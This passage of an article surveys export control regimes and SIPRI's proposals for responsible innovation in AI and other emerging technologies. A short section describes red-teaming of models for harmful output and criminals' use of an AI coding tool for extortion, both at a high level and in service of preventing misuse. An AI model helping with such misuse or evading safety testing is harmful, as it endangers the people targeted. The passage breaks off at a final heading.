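# Export controls and responsible innovation: SIPRI's proposals for governing emerging technologies

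## The export control regimes and the idea of responsible innovation

Export controls are national laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence before they send certain weapons, goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Several dozen states coordinate these laws through four informal groups, the multilateral export control regimes, which agree on common lists of sensitive items. Responsible innovation is a newer idea, used mainly in European research policy. It means that people who develop a technology should look for the harm it could do, and reduce that harm, while they are still working on it.

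Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict and arms control since 1966, have written about both the export control regimes and responsible innovation. In several publications, they argue that the regimes struggle with emerging technologies and that academia and industry must share the work of preventing misuse. Emerging technologies are fast-developing ones whose military importance is likely but not yet settled, such as artificial intelligence or 3D printing.

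### What an export control does

The basic tool is the control list, which defines each item by technical parameters. An exporter whose product matches an entry must apply for a licence. The national authority considers the item, the recipient and the stated use, and grants or refuses the licence. Lists cannot cover everything, so many states also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if it may end up in a weapons programme. States have gradually extended the rules to brokers, to goods that only pass through a port, and to intangible transfers, in which software, data or know-how leaves the country electronically or in person and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

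Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI argues in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (2019) that controls alone will not keep a determined state, even one with modest industry, from getting missiles or nuclear weapons. They can expose its attempts to buy parts, frustrate some of them and make the rest more expensive, and the delay gives other governments time for sanctions, incentives or talks. Once a state has the weapon, controls may still slow its development of the next generation. They do much less if a major supplier applies the rules loosely or helps an ally get around them. Brockmann concludes that the regimes have not failed just because a few states have pursued such weapons. That is fair, but if success means delay, the regimes are hard to evaluate, because nobody can observe how fast the same programme would have advanced without them.

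Much of what the lists cover is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also serve peaceful purposes. They also note a looser sense, common in debates about technology and society, that covers anything with a benign intended use and a harmful unintended one. One of their examples of misuse is a fake audio clip of a candidate that went viral just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. The software behind such a clip is dual-use in the looser sense, but the harm involves no weapon and need not involve an export, so export licensing may not apply.

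### The four regimes

Each regime deals with one family of weapons. The table gives Brockmann's figures.

| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Participants, 1 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear and nuclear-related materials, software and technology | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Equipment, materials, software and technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons | 43 |
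| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and other unmanned systems able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods and technologies | 42 |

The Wassenaar Arrangement still has 42 states on six continents, up from 33 founders, according to its head of secretariat (2026). The chair of the Australia Group (2025) counted representatives of 42 countries and the European Union at the group's fortieth-anniversary plenary in Sydney in July 2025, again a total of 43.

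Thirty states belonged to all four regimes in 2019, most of them Western and industrialised, including the whole Group of Seven. Membership elsewhere had large gaps. China belonged only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, India to the other three regimes, and Russia to all but the Australia Group. China and Israel, then the main exporters of military drones besides the United States, both stayed outside the missile regime. Brockmann observes that states sometimes choose to stay out of a regime to avoid restrictions on their own exports, or criticism of them.

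None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. Their guidelines and lists are politically binding, and gain legal force only when each state writes them into its own law. (The EU combines the lists of all the regimes in a single piece of dual-use legislation.) National authorities decide on each licence themselves, so two members can read the same list entry and reach opposite decisions about the same customer. Much of the regimes' work is trying to prevent this. Members tell one another which licences they have refused, and in most of the regimes they also promise to consult a member that has refused a sale before approving it themselves. Wassenaar requires only that a state approving such a sale inform the member that refused it, though its members also report some of the licences they grant.

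In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were not sharing even basic information. According to Brockmann, secure electronic systems have since solved part of the problem, but delegates told him that geopolitics still makes states reluctant to share sensitive material with every member.

The regimes decide by consensus, so one state can block a change to a control list, the admission of a new member, or even a mandate to hold talks with another regime. It can do so for reasons unrelated to weapons. In 2015, for example, Italy held up India's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime because Indian courts had charged two Italian marines with murder after an incident at sea.

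The forerunner of this system was the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western states led by the United States restricted sales of military and dual-use goods to the Eastern Bloc from 1950 onwards. COCOM disbanded in 1994, after the bloc had ceased to exist. Its only direct successor is Wassenaar, which began two years later; the other three regimes already existed alongside COCOM. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that members must run national control systems similar to those of the COCOM countries. COCOM was directed against one group of states, whereas the present regimes try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to anyone and to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms.

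Critics have long described the export control regimes as closed clubs of rich countries. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, gave the members a better answer to this criticism. It was the first instrument to require every state to have adequate export controls, in particular to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from terrorists. The resolution gives governments that lack controls a legal reason to create them, and the regimes' lists are an obvious text to copy, although the resolution does not make them binding. A growing number of non-members have adopted the lists voluntarily.

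### Responsible innovation

An export licence depends largely on who will receive a technology and whether that recipient deserves trust. René von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, finds the same thinking in a story from the early eighteenth century. The Portuguese priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão offered King John V a flying machine and warned him that criminals would use it to escape abroad. The king granted the priest the sole right to perfect it and threatened to put to death anyone who copied it. Von Schomberg, who wrote the chapter while working at the European Commission's research directorate, sees a similar approach in nuclear non-proliferation, where a few supposedly responsible governments keep control and everybody else has to trust them.

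In von Schomberg's view, most modern innovation has no single owner. Many firms and laboratories contribute to it, the market spreads the results, and users find purposes that the makers never considered. Surgeons, for instance, have used Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games, to help with keyhole operations. Since no one party can answer for the consequences, von Schomberg wants everyone involved to share responsibility for the innovation process itself. He defines responsible research and innovation as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive" and consider together whether the process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. The purpose is to integrate scientific and technical advances properly into society.

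The three criteria are fairly concrete in his European setting. An acceptable product complies with the EU's safety standards and Charter of Fundamental Rights. A sustainable one serves the EU's goal of sustainable development, and a desirable one advances aims in the EU treaty, such as quality of life or equality between women and men. A laboratory in California or Shenzhen has no such treaty to consult, which is a difficulty for a method meant to reduce international risks. Boulanin and colleagues suggest the United Nations' sustainable development goals as a reference point for AI.

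Von Schomberg explains mutual responsiveness mostly through cases that lacked it. When Monsanto brought genetically modified soya to Europe in the mid-1990s, regulators looked only at safety, and environmental groups felt they had little influence on the technology's direction. The groups rejected the soya outright, and the conflict hurt the rest of the industry. In the Netherlands, a project for electronic patient records cost 300 million euros over 15 years before the senate voted it down in 2011 over privacy questions that its developers had taken up far too late.

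These cases show that ignoring critics can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence that listening early would have saved the products. Von Schomberg's own example of better conduct is BASF, which consulted environmental groups at length about a genetically modified potato but still withdrew it from the European market.

Scholars usually divide responsible innovation into four dimensions, following *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013). Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed these dimensions partly alongside a British-funded project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

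- **Anticipation** means thinking at an early stage about possible consequences, and about what remains uncertain.
- **Reflexivity** means that researchers examine their own assumptions, including the assumption that they have defined the problem correctly.
- **Inclusion** asks them to bring in people from outside the project, such as users, critics and those who would live with the results, early enough for their views to change the work. Informing the public about a finished product does not count.
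- **Responsiveness** means acting on what comes out of all this, by altering the design, slowing down or stopping.

Inclusion is probably the hardest of the four to reconcile with security work. The regimes keep their discussions confidential, and a developer who invites the public to think through every way of misusing a product may give some people ideas for doing so.

In 2013 von Schomberg conceded that responsible innovation had no agreed definition. In *International handbook on responsible innovation*, von Schomberg and Hankins (2019) wrote that his 2013 definition captured what the field had in common. Von Schomberg was judging his own work, although Boulanin and colleagues also call the definition frequently cited.

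Boulanin and colleagues use a version of responsible innovation that is closer to risk management. Developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, estimate how likely and how large they are, and use the results to limit or guide the design. Boulanin and colleagues present this as a method with no fixed procedure that works for any technology and any kind of risk. They give deliberate misuse far more prominence than von Schomberg's chapter does. He was chiefly concerned with the unintended side effects of many people's well-meant work, and he thought the fear of a mad scientist was out of place in modern innovation. Export controls, however, exist because some buyers do mean harm. Boulanin and colleagues are applying a method developed around accidents and neglected stakeholders to adversaries as well, who will adapt to whatever safeguards a developer puts in place.

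### The SIPRI publications

Brockmann took a master's degree in non-proliferation at King's College London and was an intern at Germany's export licensing authority. He worked at SIPRI from 2017 to 2022 and since 2023 has been an independent consultant and a non-resident senior researcher for the institute, according to SIPRI's profile *Kolja Brockmann*. His December 2019 report, subtitled "The Case for Inter-regime Dialogue and Coordination", draws on interviews and briefings with 12 current and former regime delegates and officials. It recommends mandated but informal meetings between delegates of two or more regimes, above all on technologies such as AI, robotics and 3D printing that concern several regimes at once. Academics and companies would take part mainly as guests at track 1.5 meetings, which are unofficial talks between officials and outside experts. The report does not propose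 responsible innovation. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) did so eleven months later in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General had named responsible research and innovation as a way for academia, business and governments to reduce the risks of new technologies, and the three researchers applied it to the military use of AI. They advised arms control specialists to build on existing responsible-AI initiatives and on export control and compliance systems. In a November 2025 report on civilian AI, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink argue that systematic responsible innovation could prevent or soften most of the risks to peace and security. They also argue that the AI community will not achieve this through self-governance, so governments must coordinate and ensure that minimum standards apply to everyone.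 Brockmann is not an author of the 2025 report, but its acknowledgements thank him for his support, and SIPRI lists him among the research staff of its project on responsible innovation in civilian AI.

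## Why control lists lag behind technology, and the 2019 report's remedy

A control list is useful only while its entries match the technology that people are selling. Brockmann's 2019 report explains why the regimes struggle to keep their lists up to date and proposes that they talk to one another more.

### How a list changes

Each regime has its own procedure for changing its control list, but the steps are similar. One or more states formally propose adding, altering or deleting an item, and justify the change against the regime's criteria, which differ between regimes. In Wassenaar, an item's availability from non-members counts against adding it, presumably because a licence requirement would then cost members sales without keeping the item from anyone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal criterion of this kind. The Wassenaar criterion becomes harder to satisfy as China, a non-member,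 gets better at the technologies under discussion.

Technical experts from the member states review the proposal, and then all the members must agree to it. Each state then puts the change into its own law, which in the EU can take most of a year. Wassenaar's members met on 4 and 5 December 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), but the European Commission didn't adopt the corresponding EU list until 8 September 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then had two months to object. The list came into force in mid-November.

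Brockmann writes that a change within a regime often takes two to four years, though members sometimes move faster when they widely agree that a matter is urgent. Wassenaar handles the most changes. In June 2019 its members had 102 national proposals and discussion papers to consider, and Wassenaar says it resolves about 80 per cent of them each year. That rate seems inconsistent with two to four years per change. Perhaps most proposals are small corrections, or "resolved" includes those that members rejected. Either way, the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how quickly a regime can list something entirely new.

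### Why AI and 3D printing fit badly

The procedure suits products with a known military use and measurable performance. With an emerging technology, members must agree first that there is a threat, and then that export controls are a sensible response, before they can start on the wording. The technology may have few applications and much hype, so national experts can reasonably disagree about the risk. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, because a state that leads in a technology may not want other members to know how advanced its laboratories are, and a state with a promising industry worries about its exports. Meanwhile, the technology and the market keep changing, so the proposers may have to redraft.

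Entries are also hard to word, because each needs technical parameters that separate the machines of concern from all the others. In 2019 nobody had found such parameters for 3D printers, most of which were general-purpose machines, and there were no agreed international standards to draw on. Brockmann adds that an entry must not produce more licence applications than the authorities can handle or quickly become obsolete. These two demands conflict when performance improves quickly. A threshold that only the best machines reach today may cover half the market in a few years, but one set high enough to avoid that would cover almost nothing now.

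Staffing also contributes to the lag. Some governments have no technical experts in their licensing authority and send the same one or two people to every meeting. Large exporting countries have more staff, but a broad control-list entry would also bring them more licence applications, so they resist it too.

AI, robotics and 3D printing can each help to make or improve conventional, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they concern several regimes. Each regime has different members and discusses the technologies separately, and agreeing on the risk gets harder as more regimes are involved. Brockmann's detail on this comes mostly from 3D printing. He names AI as a priority but doesn't work through an AI case, and he says little about what a list entry for AI would measure.

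Control lists can overlap without causing problems. For example, three regimes control the same kind of high-performance resin-impregnated fibre because it is used in rocket motor casings, fighter jets and gas centrifuge rotors. Such overlapping entries often share technical parameters, even where the exact values differ. Problems arise when two regimes measure the same product in different ways.

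### Machine tools and 3D printers

This happened with machine tools, which cut metal and other materials into precise shapes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines the tools it controls mainly by accuracy, meaning how far the machine may end up from its target position. Wassenaar did too until 2015, when it switched to unidirectional positioning repeatability, which measures how closely the machine's final positions agree when it repeats the same command, always approaching from the same side. A machine that always stops 0.02 millimetres too far to the left is highly repeatable but not very accurate.

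An exporter, or a licensing officer whose national list combines both entries, may therefore have to check one machine against two different measures. Experts from the two regimes met to look for a solution but had not found one by late 2019, because members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group disagreed about using repeatability in the nuclear context. Brockmann reports that some delegates still thought the talks worthwhile because they left with a better understanding of the technical problem and the remaining options.

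Talks on 3D printing between the Missile Technology Control Regime and Wassenaar started better, because neither regime had an existing control list entry to defend. Experts held a series of meetings on the technology, its risks and possible controls, while members put forward a wide variety of proposals. By the end of 2019, no regime had adopted an entry specific to 3D printing. Brockmann still credits the talks with helping to prevent conflicting or overlapping controls, and several member states told him they valued the talks.

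This is his best example, but it is hard to assess. Regimes that list nothing cannot contradict one another, and the proposals might have failed anyway for lack of usable parameters. But the contrast with machine tools supports one part of his argument, that regimes should discuss a technology before any of them has listed it.

### What the 2019 report recommends

Besides talks on emerging technologies, Brockmann recommends dialogue between the regimes on guidance documents. The regimes write these separately, although all four share problems such as intangible transfers. A state that belongs to every regime often presents the same national guidance four times.

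The delegates who meet have a mandate to discuss one defined topic, but they cannot decide anything. They report back, and any change to a list still goes through the ordinary procedure. Brockmann suggests a standing mechanism or standard process, so that members need not negotiate the arrangements afresh each time, and offers as a model one that the missile regime's technical experts had recently developed. He sets six conditions for a successful meeting:

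1. Somebody has clear responsibility for preparing it, either a secretariat or the chair of a suitable expert group.
2. The topic allows a technical or practical discussion that stays away from politically sensitive matters.
3. Members agree beforehand on what the delegates will discuss and what information they may share.
4. The goal is limited and realistic, and all members see some benefit in it.
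5. Both delegations have clear mandates that are compatible with each other.
6. The delegations consult in advance about likely difficulties and how to run the discussion.

These points come from experience. Drawing on five current and former delegates, Brockmann describes how much effort is wasted when one delegation is authorized only to give a scripted presentation.

Academics and companies do not take part in these talks, only in track 1.5 meetings. Brockmann recommends more such meetings, with more funding, on technologies still too controversial for the regimes to discuss with each other. He concedes that the meetings rarely lead to concrete results in the regimes. Several delegates told him there were too few workshops on the technical questions then under discussion. SIPRI often organises such workshops and so has an interest in the recommendation, although the delegates' complaint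 suggests that the shortage is real.

He also advises governments that lack technical staff to look for expertise in universities and research institutes. In each case, governments still decide what to control.

The evidence behind the report is limited. Because the regimes' work is confidential, Brockmann gives neither the names nor the countries of the 12 delegates and officials he spoke to. Readers cannot tell whether the 12 came mostly from Western states, or whether any represented a government that had blocked talks. His explanation of why the machine-tool talks failed relies on correspondence with one government adviser, who also supplied the report's comparison of what the four lists cover. Much of the praise for dialogue comes from delegates to the regimes, who may well have taken part in it.

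### Obstacles and reception

Brockmann expects inter-regime meetings to remain the exception, mainly because the regimes have different members and states do not like to share confidential information with outsiders. The Australia Group had seldom taken part because a state that belonged to all the other regimes objected. He does not name the state, but Russia and South Africa both fit the description. Within Wassenaar, the conflict between Russia and Ukraine was already holding up contentious proposals for dialogue before 2019.

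To coordinate across regimes, members also have to negotiate a mandate, find a host and then discuss the results in each regime, which can make a slow list change even slower. Most regime chairs serve for only a year, which is often too short to finish a complicated discussion. Some members see little point in coordinating particular list entries when the regimes judge them by different criteria.

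The report received modest attention. WorldECR, a trade publication on export controls, ran an extract from Brockmann's text in September 2020. SIPRI's 2020 yearbook cited the report on some members' resistance to discussing regime matters with non-members. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes that includes SIPRI, lists it among publications. None of these is an independent test of its argument, and two come from SIPRI or a network it belongs to. Wassenaar's experts still have contacts with their counterparts in the missile and nuclear regimes, but those contacts began before the report, so they are not evidence of its influence.

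### Deadlock since 2022

Geopolitics was one of several obstacles to updating control lists in 2019, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it the most serious. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in mid-2026 that Russia had been using its membership of the three regimes other than the Australia Group to veto new list items. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the regimes agreed in 2024.

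The regimes have nevertheless kept working. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook that Brockmann co-wrote, describes incremental updates to the lists during 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Informal expert contacts with the missile and nuclear regimes also continued, so the kind of dialogue Brockmann recommended has continued during the war, at least at a low level.

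Individual states and the EU made the more important additions outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to Bromley and Maletta, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but its members used it to discuss the controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that states and the EU later adopted.

The EU's dual-use list normally follows what the regimes have agreed, so in a January 2024 white paper the Commission looked for a legal way to add items that most members of a regime supported but a few had blocked. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* describes the provision it settled on, Article 17(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets the Commission amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further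 commitments, also as Wassenaar members, and the Commission added the items.

Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) notes that people often call this arrangement "Wassenaar minus one". The arrangement relies on a generous reading of the law, since Wassenaar itself had adopted none of these controls.

The Commission has since used the same route again. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the next update combined decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with more of these additional commitments. The items covered include chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. AEB's *Check your material master*, a software company's guide for exporters, gives 20 November 2026 as the date the update took effect. The guide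 also mentions a new control on equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials, the class that includes explosives and propellants. Defining a printer by such a specialised material may avoid the problem Brockmann described in 2019, when nobody could separate the dangerous machines from the general-purpose ones.

Inter-regime dialogue can help states that disagree about how to measure a machine tool, but these events show that it can do little about a state determined to block new controls. Such a state can also refuse the mandate for a dialogue.

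There are other difficulties besides Russia. The United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, often going beyond the regimes' lists, and China has responded with its own controls on critical minerals. Bromley and Maletta note that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contacts with foreign governments. Brockmann's second condition was that the topic be free of political sensitivities. AI depends on the same advanced chips, and treating it as a purely technical subject is much harder now than it was in 2019.

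### Smaller groups of like-minded states

If one member can block everything, the obvious alternative is for the others to coordinate without it. *Multilateral export controls*, an August 2024 paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls for closer coordination among like-minded industrial suppliers. It recommends keeping the regimes, partly because strategic competitors can still hold technical debates there, and using more diplomacy to win non-members' support for export controls. Other commentators have gone further and proposed alternative arrangements. Bromley and Maletta reply that these proposals have gained little support, and they take the regimes' survival as a sign that the regimes do something the alternatives cannot.

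Brockmann found that delegates in small groups could speak frankly and get quick answers from people they had known for years. But these groups are exclusive, depend heavily on personalities and may break up when delegates move on. He also doubts that like-minded states agree as easily as people assume. Members of the Australia Group and of the EU often struggle to reach consensus on entirely new list items, because their industries compete even when their governments are friendly.

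A small group also has less reach. Molnár (2026) points out in *General Debate Statement* that Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside its membership. Any government can also copy its lists. The regimes' controls apply regardless of the buyer, and Bromley and Maletta fear that controls aimed at particular states will make the whole system look like a tool of rivalry. That would matter most with governments that already see the regimes as a club for rich countries.

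How much a group loses by being small depends on the technology. Few countries can make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and Russia is not one of them, so leaving Russia out of an agreement on such equipment weakens it little. A similar agreement on 3D printers or drones would achieve much less if China stayed outside. So far the EU has avoided a complete break with Wassenaar, since it takes proposals that Wassenaar's experts have already discussed and skips only the final vote. This works as long as governments keep sending experts to the meetings.

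Bromley and Maletta instead suggest reviewing China's stalled applications to the three regimes it has not joined, though they admit that this would be very difficult at present. China's membership would bring a major supplier into the regimes but also give another state a veto.

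## Responsible innovation in companies and universities

Responsible innovation relies on people in laboratories and industry to look for possible harm before there is anything to export. Although a single state can block a new control-list entry, it cannot veto how a laboratory in another country designs and releases its work.

### The 2020 report on military AI

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues proposed responsible innovation as a way to pursue the aims of arms control for military AI. They were concerned with humanitarian risks, such as harm to civilians, and strategic risks, such as instability between rival powers. Either can arise when researchers develop the technology, when it spreads, or when armed forces use it. According to Stanley-Lockman's summary of the argument in *Emerging AI governance for international security* (2021), the risk of misuse begins before anyone decides to build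 a system, so preventing harm early could partly make up for the difficulties of arms control.

Stanley-Lockman connects this with a dilemma that the academic David Collingridge described some forty years earlier: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Control lists suffer from the second half of the dilemma, because the regimes' members seldom agree until a technology's military importance is clear. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, also wants checks early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. But early checks run into the first half. Doctoral students at SIPRI's later workshops said it took quite some imagination to think of harmful uses for their work.

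The 2020 report also considers what knowledge and means developers would need. In a later SIPRI publication, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) write that researchers need training to recognise the risks, and that universities and companies have to pay for this training and set up procedures for assessing projects. Some assessments also require specialists from other fields.

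Boulanin and colleagues wanted to build on the internal compliance programmes that many companies and universities already use to make sure they obey export control law. The staff who run these programmes check what a technology can do and who will receive it, so they could look at wider risks too. Some large universities have a review board that advises on misuse, export control and ethics together. However, a compliance officer can clear a project once no export control applies to it, even if the project is still dangerous.

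The other foundation was the many responsible-AI initiatives that companies and professional bodies had started. These mostly dealt with social harms such as discrimination and job losses, because civilian developers tended to see peace and security as a matter for people who built military AI. SIPRI had already asked the private sector to do more about weapons risks. WorldECR's *Self-governance and compliance could reduce emerging tech risk* describes an earlier SIPRI study, BIO PLUS X, on how AI, robotics and 3D printing could help people make biological weapons. The study suggested, among other things, that companies strengthen their self-governance and compliance standards.

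### Identifying and rating the risks

In the 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks of civilian AI by cause. Misuse means deliberately using a system in a way its makers would find harmful. In 2025, for example, criminals used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to choose what data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. Accidental harm involves no malice and can occur even when a system works as designed, as when social media algorithms that recommend posts users will like make politics more polarised. Structural risks come from the progress of AI as a whole, for example if it shifts military power between states.

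Righetti and Boulanin explain how to rate such risks for open-source robotics. The likelihood of misuse depends on how finished the work is, how its makers release it and how much skill misusing it would take. A theoretical paper is harder to misuse than tested software with good documentation, and flight software for drones is a greater worry than an open-source surgical robot.

SIPRI illustrates risk evaluation with a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. Developers can then accept the risk, reduce it, avoid it by pausing or not publishing, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or a government. They should also weigh the benefits of openness, such as faster scientific progress.

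The matrix is easy to use, but it gives an unlikely disaster (1 × 3) the same score as a very likely nuisance (3 × 1). That score of 3 is medium in Righetti and Boulanin's grid but low in their key. For weapons, rare and severe cases matter most, so a team would do better to consider severity separately.

Developers may also be poor judges of their own work. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that biases and limited knowledge lead scientists to make mistakes when weighing risks against benefits, and that they should share the task with more impartial judges. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, adds that focusing on researchers' intentions misses the harm that arises later, as others share and repurpose their work. Outside experts have biases too. In SIPRI's consultations, AI specialists tended to stress what was new about a threat, while specialists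 in the affected field compared it with older technologies and were less impressed.

### What companies do

By November 2025, twelve companies on SIPRI's list had published a safety framework, a document that describes which risks a company looks for in its models and how it responds to them. Boulanin and colleagues found that all twelve treat misuse as a priority. The list includes the large American developers, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

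The companies evaluate their models mainly in two ways. One is the benchmark, which works like an exam. Specialists in a field such as biosecurity write a large set of questions with known answers, ranging from undergraduate material to obscure published knowledge, and the company counts how many the model answers correctly. Software can mark the answers, which makes it easy to compare models. However, the score depends on the quality of the questions, is a poor measure of the depth of a model's knowledge, and can mislead if the answers were in the model's training data.

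In red-teaming, people or another AI system act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. Companies told SIPRI that they value the method because they can repeat it after changing their safeguards. It takes a lot of time, and the results depend on the testers. OpenAI found that the experts who tested GPT-4 varied in skill, creativity and motivation. Testers can also look for the wrong things. With two earlier models, OpenAI concentrated on malicious software and misleading political content, but found that users were also producing racist role-play and spam for a dubious medical product.

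Companies use the results to choose safeguards. During development, they can filter harmful material out of a model's training data, add a filter that checks its answers, or program a drone to stay out of protected areas. After release, they can ask users for identification, supply only approved customers, limit the number of requests, monitor use, and refuse software updates to anyone who breaks the rules. Boston Dynamics developed its own methods for detecting when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. Some of these checks resemble export licensing because they depend on who the customer is and what they intend to do.

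Safeguards such as filters slow a chatbot down and often block harmless requests because of a single word. A policy without technical enforcement may achieve little. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes any use of its products as weapons. Yet both states and armed groups have used civilian drones in war, and DJI's drones have appeared on a massive scale in Ukraine.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice. The forum publishes briefings on topics such as red-teaming, but its members reveal few technical details. Company representatives told SIPRI that publishing a full account of their tests and safeguards would help people get around them, and that they preferred to share this information with one another and with government AI institutes. Outside experts want more openness.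 Boulanin and colleagues suggest that companies give vetted outsiders access to their models without the usual safety restrictions, which would allow independent tests without making the methods public.

### What academics can do

University laboratories mostly do basic research, and their main decision is what to publish. Boulanin and colleagues and Righetti and Boulanin both stress that they need not choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Researchers have several other options:

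- They can consult the university's ethics board before publication. Most boards wait for researchers to come to them, and junior researchers often don't, sometimes even when they have a duty to.
- They can leave out dangerous details. Scientists who showed that a drug-discovery model could design new toxic molecules published only the general logic of the experiment.
- They can release a version with reduced functions, or release the work in stages and watch for misuse in between.
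- They can give access only to people who identify themselves and state their purpose, which is already common practice in the gene synthesis industry.
- They can check that research partners will not pass on sensitive parts of the work.
- They can use peer review to find out what harmful applications their colleagues foresee.

Righetti and Boulanin also propose screening robotics papers before they appear online. bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, already screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, but robotics has no similar system. They acknowledge that screening is sensitive and that laboratories, companies or governments could use it as an excuse to stop sharing their research openly, so they ask for clear rules and for risk categories drawn up by the robotics community. These decisions matter most before release, because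 anyone who has copied open code can keep using it.

### The project with the United Nations

Much of this advice comes from a project that SIPRI ran with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which the EU funded under a decision of November 2022. The project's main teaching product is UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (July 2025). The handbook explains how decisions about developing and releasing civilian AI affect the risk of misuse, and offers activities that professors can use in technical classes.

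UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes how the organisers tried out this material with master's and doctoral students. The first three workshops, in Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon, had 60 participants in total, from countries including China, India and Iran. In Tallinn and Lisbon, the students took turns attacking and defending in invented scenarios and made their own risk assessments. The project also reached officials and industry. An event alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2024 drew more than 60 people, and a session at a UN-organised AI summit in Geneva in July 2025 drew over 200.

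Attendance is a weak measure of uptake because it does not show how many universities teach from the handbook or whether the students now handle their research differently. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as exceptions that have made some effort to teach responsible innovation widely. Three of the four helped with the project's events.

### The evidence

The 2025 report draws on desk research and on consultations with more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025. These included seven dialogues with people from several sectors, six closed meetings with companies, five student workshops and four discussions with professors. The consultations are a good source on what developers do and what gets in their way, but a weaker one on whether their precautions work, since companies were describing their own conduct and many speakers were anonymous.

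SIPRI also surveyed a small group of experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. The experts rated their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5, then judged whether generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, was "game-changing" in each area. The averages below are calculated from the published answers.

| Use of AI for | Average concern | Called generative AI game-changing |
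|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as deception or surveillance | 4.9 (15 answers) | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 4.4 (15 answers) | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 (14 answers) | 3 of 11 |

Fourteen of the 15 experts surveyed gave political misuse the highest possible score, which measures how worried they were, not how much harm had occurred. The group was very small, and SIPRI chose whom to invite. The published results are undated, but UNODA records a two-day dialogue with 15 experts in September 2023. If the answers come from that meeting, they are more than three years old.

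The 2025 report does not measure any fall in harm. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics told the researchers that their safeguards had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They may well be right, but SIPRI does not count the attempts they stopped or missed, or compare them with a company that took fewer precautions. Boulanin and colleagues also give preventive measures as one of several reasons for AI's limited effect on the 2024 elections, but the elections are poor evidence for any one reason without a way to separate it from the others.

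Their claim that responsible innovation could prevent or soften most of the risks is therefore a judgement. It is most plausible for misuse, where a company can refuse a request or close an account, and much less plausible for structural risks. If AI upsets the balance of power between states, careful work by each developer may not change that. Boulanin and colleagues themselves expect geopolitical trouble whether companies share their models openly or restrict them. Righetti and Boulanin suggest systematically documenting real cases of misuse in robotics, which would at least show which technologies people misuse and for what purposes.

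### Competition, money and careers

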